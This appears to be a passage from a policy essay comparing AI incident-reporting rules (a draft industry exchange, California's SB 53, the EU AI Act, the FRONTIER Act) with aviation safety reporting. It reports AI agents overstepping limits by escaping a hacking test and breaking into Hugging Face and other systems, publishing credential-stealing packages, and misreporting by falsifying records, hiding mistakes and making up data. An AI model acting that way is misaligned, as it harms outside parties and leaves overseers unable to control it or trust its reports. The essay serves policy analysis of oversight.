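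A reader of Accascina's article doubted that legislators would offer AI companies a similar waiver after a summer of escapes. The reader also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports, while outsiders usually can't see what happens inside a developer. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record, which is probably a fair claim.

Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance, and Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, raised the problem of one company largely directing a consortium. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in September that it had taken in the alliance, which should reduce Nvidia's control but doesn't create a public custodian. That month, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic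 belonged to the alliance when the draft appeared, so the scheme might start without the two developers whose agents had prompted it.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face incident.

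Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require physical injury or enormous damage, and nobody was hurt in July. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It applies only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to bring it out, and if the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an escape, so the first condition was probably met. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, but METR later found that agents had falsified records, which makes deception easier to argue. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet, and a company can't easily judge it before investigating. Arnold and Llerena object that a law shouldn't require a company to have this kind of information before reporting,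 because a report is supposed to produce it.

Even a covered incident would require only a brief report. Under California's SB 53, a developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The report would not have to include the decision to let the test continue on 27 June.

A California executive order has since told state agencies to recommend a better definition. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposes that the new text require developers to report observable events, such as a model escaping its controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony, and wants developers to keep evidence for five years. A duty to maintain reasonable means of detection would stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for incidents.

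The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished products and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers death, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, it would exclude a break-in where intruders copied data.

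The Commission's guidelines and its voluntary Code of Practice also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. They don't bind the courts, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The main model in the July incident was internal, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had gone on sale on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. OpenAI reported that incident to the AI Office, but not one from May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

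In the US Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill would require every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing to report theft of a model, deception by a model outside a test of deception, or loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. It would replace the three states' reporting rules and would not create any power to investigate. A required report would contain little more than California's does, though later regulations could add to it.

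| Rule | First report due | Recipient | Covers an escape that injures nobody? | Can the report be used against the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | 4 business days | The exchange | Yes, if the agent enters someone else's system | Yes, because regulators and victims keep their rights |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Arguably not | Yes, because the law promises no immunity |
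| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | Probably, if it is a serious breach | It is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can act on the facts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Probably, as loss of control | The same department could suspend the model |

The California deadlines come from Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm.

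Under all three legal regimes, the company would report to a government that can also penalise it. Only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on these models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for another 90. Companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day. Pilots distrusted the FAA's reporting programme in 1975 for a similar reason. Companies can't decline to take part, as pilots did, but they can interpret the duty narrowly and write short reports.

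A company might also be reporting a possible crime. The Institute for Law & AI thinks prosecutors could arguably apply America's main anti-hacking law when a developer's AI agents break into other people's systems, although courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent. Aviation's reporting system offers no protection for crimes either.

The Institute suggests that the EU could create a safe harbour like aviation's, or at least treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith. Waiving all penalties would be riskier for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who escapes a fine still has a strong personal reason not to crash, but a developer that bears little of the loss may skip a worthwhile precaution unless it expects to pay for the harm. William Reynard considered it essential to promise not to use the report itself against the reporter. That promise would leave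 the company liable for the event, but it offers little protection when the event is secret, because investigators can learn from the report where to look.

Combining a discount for reporting with a penalty for concealment could work better. Suppose a regulator fines a company 40 for an incident it discovers and 20 for one the company reports, and would discover 30% of unreported incidents. A silent company pays 12 on average, which is less than 20, so it stays silent despite the discount. By the reporting inequality, the regulator also needs a heavier penalty for concealment, a better chance of discovery, or both, so the proposals for detection and evidence matter as much as the size of the fine.

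### What developers have disclosed voluntarily

Because so little reporting is clearly compulsory, most of what the public knows about incidents since July comes from companies that chose to disclose it or from outsiders. On the day SAFE appeared, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the limits of their tests. Anthropic, already known for its model's visa applications, had also disclosed intrusions into real systems. In the comments on Accascina's article, the reader who doubted the waiver claimed that Anthropic had not searched its own logs until OpenAI came forward. If so, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents that no penalty had uncovered.

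On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), people had edited the wiki about 20 times in the previous decade before OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public and promised to set rules within weeks for disclosing such behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the European code OpenAI had signed sets no deadline for reporting an event of this kind.

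OpenAI published its framework and disclosed six new incidents on 16 September. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes the incidents as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

These six disclosures are better evidence of candour than OpenAI's confession in July, because Hugging Face already had an address that pointed to OpenAI, whereas outsiders would have had trouble discovering that a model had made up data. But they were also easier to disclose, because inventing data is less embarrassing than breaking into another company. OpenAI would give stronger evidence of candour by volunteering an incident that is both hidden and serious. The Institute for Law & AI mentions a June breach of an Australian government health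 portal, and says that OpenAI has not stated whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

A company that sets its own rules also decides what counts as an incident, and nobody else can penalise it for a missed deadline. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that American transparency laws would not cover these events and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". He wants legislators to expand the laws. OpenAI has called for common global standards. These would suit a company that already discloses, because competitors that say nothing currently look safer.

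Outside researchers need somewhere to report the flaws they find. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* reports that even experienced researchers often don't know where to submit a flaw, and that telling one developer does nothing to warn others. Many flaws end up on social media instead. The article's team has built a voluntary reporting channel, but it can't make recipients act on the reports they receive.

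### Employees who report

The rules discussed so far mostly protect or threaten companies, but the employee who sees an alarm may fear a manager rather than a regulator.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 protects employees who warn their employer or a regulator about a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. This special protection applies only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

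An on-call engineer at OpenAI who wanted to stop the hacking test on 27 June would have struggled to meet that standard. The engineer knew about an improvised message board and perhaps about some unauthorised internet access, but neither obviously endangered 50 lives. General employment law might have protected the engineer for reporting that someone had broken the law, but it isn't clear that anyone had. Companies benefit most from hearing about a danger before it is unmistakable, when the law gives the person reporting it less protection.

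Retaliation is also hard to prove, because an employer may have an unrelated reason for dismissing someone who has complained. Nguyen and colleagues drew attention to OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers who had raised alarms, but the sequence alone doesn't prove retaliation. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. The law also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and to update them on what happens to their reports.

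The FRONTIER Act offers weaker protection for whistleblowers. An earlier draft protected them across the industry, but the sponsors left those provisions out of the bill they introduced. The bill's confidential channel would accept reports from any member of the public, including employees, but the bill would not stop a company from firing employees who used it. SAFE's draft invites reports from organisations and independent researchers, but Axios' list of those invited does not include employees acting on their own.

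Aviation gives staff more support. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and Wei and Heim note that it runs some of them in partnership with unions. A union can negotiate what happens to people who report, and can warn members if a company breaks its promise. AI developers have almost no unions. Anonymity is also harder to provide there, because only a handful of people may have known about a test, so a manager can often work out who made the report.

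### How well aviation fits

Wei and Heim call NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting, but doubt that AI developers can copy it, partly because of the industry's size and secrecy. NASA can hide a pilot among thousands of others. The FRONTIER Act's strictest category would contain about five companies, so if one of them lost control of a model during a hacking test, a reader who followed the news could often guess which from an anonymised notice. Anonymising a report therefore protects an AI company much less than it protects a pilot.

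Trade secrets are harder to separate from the causes of incidents in AI than in aviation. An airline loses little by warning competitors about a misleading approach chart, because the warning doesn't help them sell more tickets. But the way a developer trained a model can be both a cause of an incident and one of the company's most valuable secrets. SAFE's members could more easily share lessons about weak containers and missed alarms, which were also important causes of the July incident.

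AI systems change quickly, so a developer may have replaced a model before a two-year investigation finishes. An aircraft type can fly for decades, so a repair recommended two years after an accident still protects many passengers. Such quick replacement weakens the case for detailed findings about one model, but matters less for findings about the organisation. For example, a rule that staff must stop a test when they can't explain an alarm will apply just as well to the next model.

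Investigators have no agreed method for working out why a model did something. OpenAI and METR read many of the same records and disagreed about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. The evidence may also be getting worse. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the written reasoning of a newer model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Air crash investigators don't have this problem with flight recorders, because an aircraft has no influence over what its recorder captures.

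AI investigators have an advantage over crash investigators because they can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition at a time. OpenAI did this when it tested how far its customer safeguards reduced attacks. Usually only the developer can run these experiments, so an independent body would need access to the models as well as the records.

AI also has no agreed measure of use comparable to miles flown in aviation. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that people trust aviation partly because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. He argues that without such figures for AI, the public will blame careful companies for the harm that careless ones do.

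AI developers would also need legislation to get an investigative body as durable as aviation's. The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly modelled on the NTSB, and in 2024 the board reported serious failures by Microsoft after reviewing a breach at the company. But the board existed under an executive order and could not compel anyone to testify. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating a breach of American telephone networks. Congress created the NTSB by statute, so a department can't abolish it.

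For blame, the most important difference between aviation and AI development is who gets hurt. The pilot is on the aircraft with the passengers, and an airline whose aircraft crashes loses the aircraft, its reputation and perhaps its customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not agreed to the test and could not make it safer. Giving OpenAI immunity so that it would speak more freely would have meant that Hugging Face gave up its claim. Hugging Face might accept that in return for a full account and compensation, but neither OpenAI nor the government should promise immunity without asking it first.
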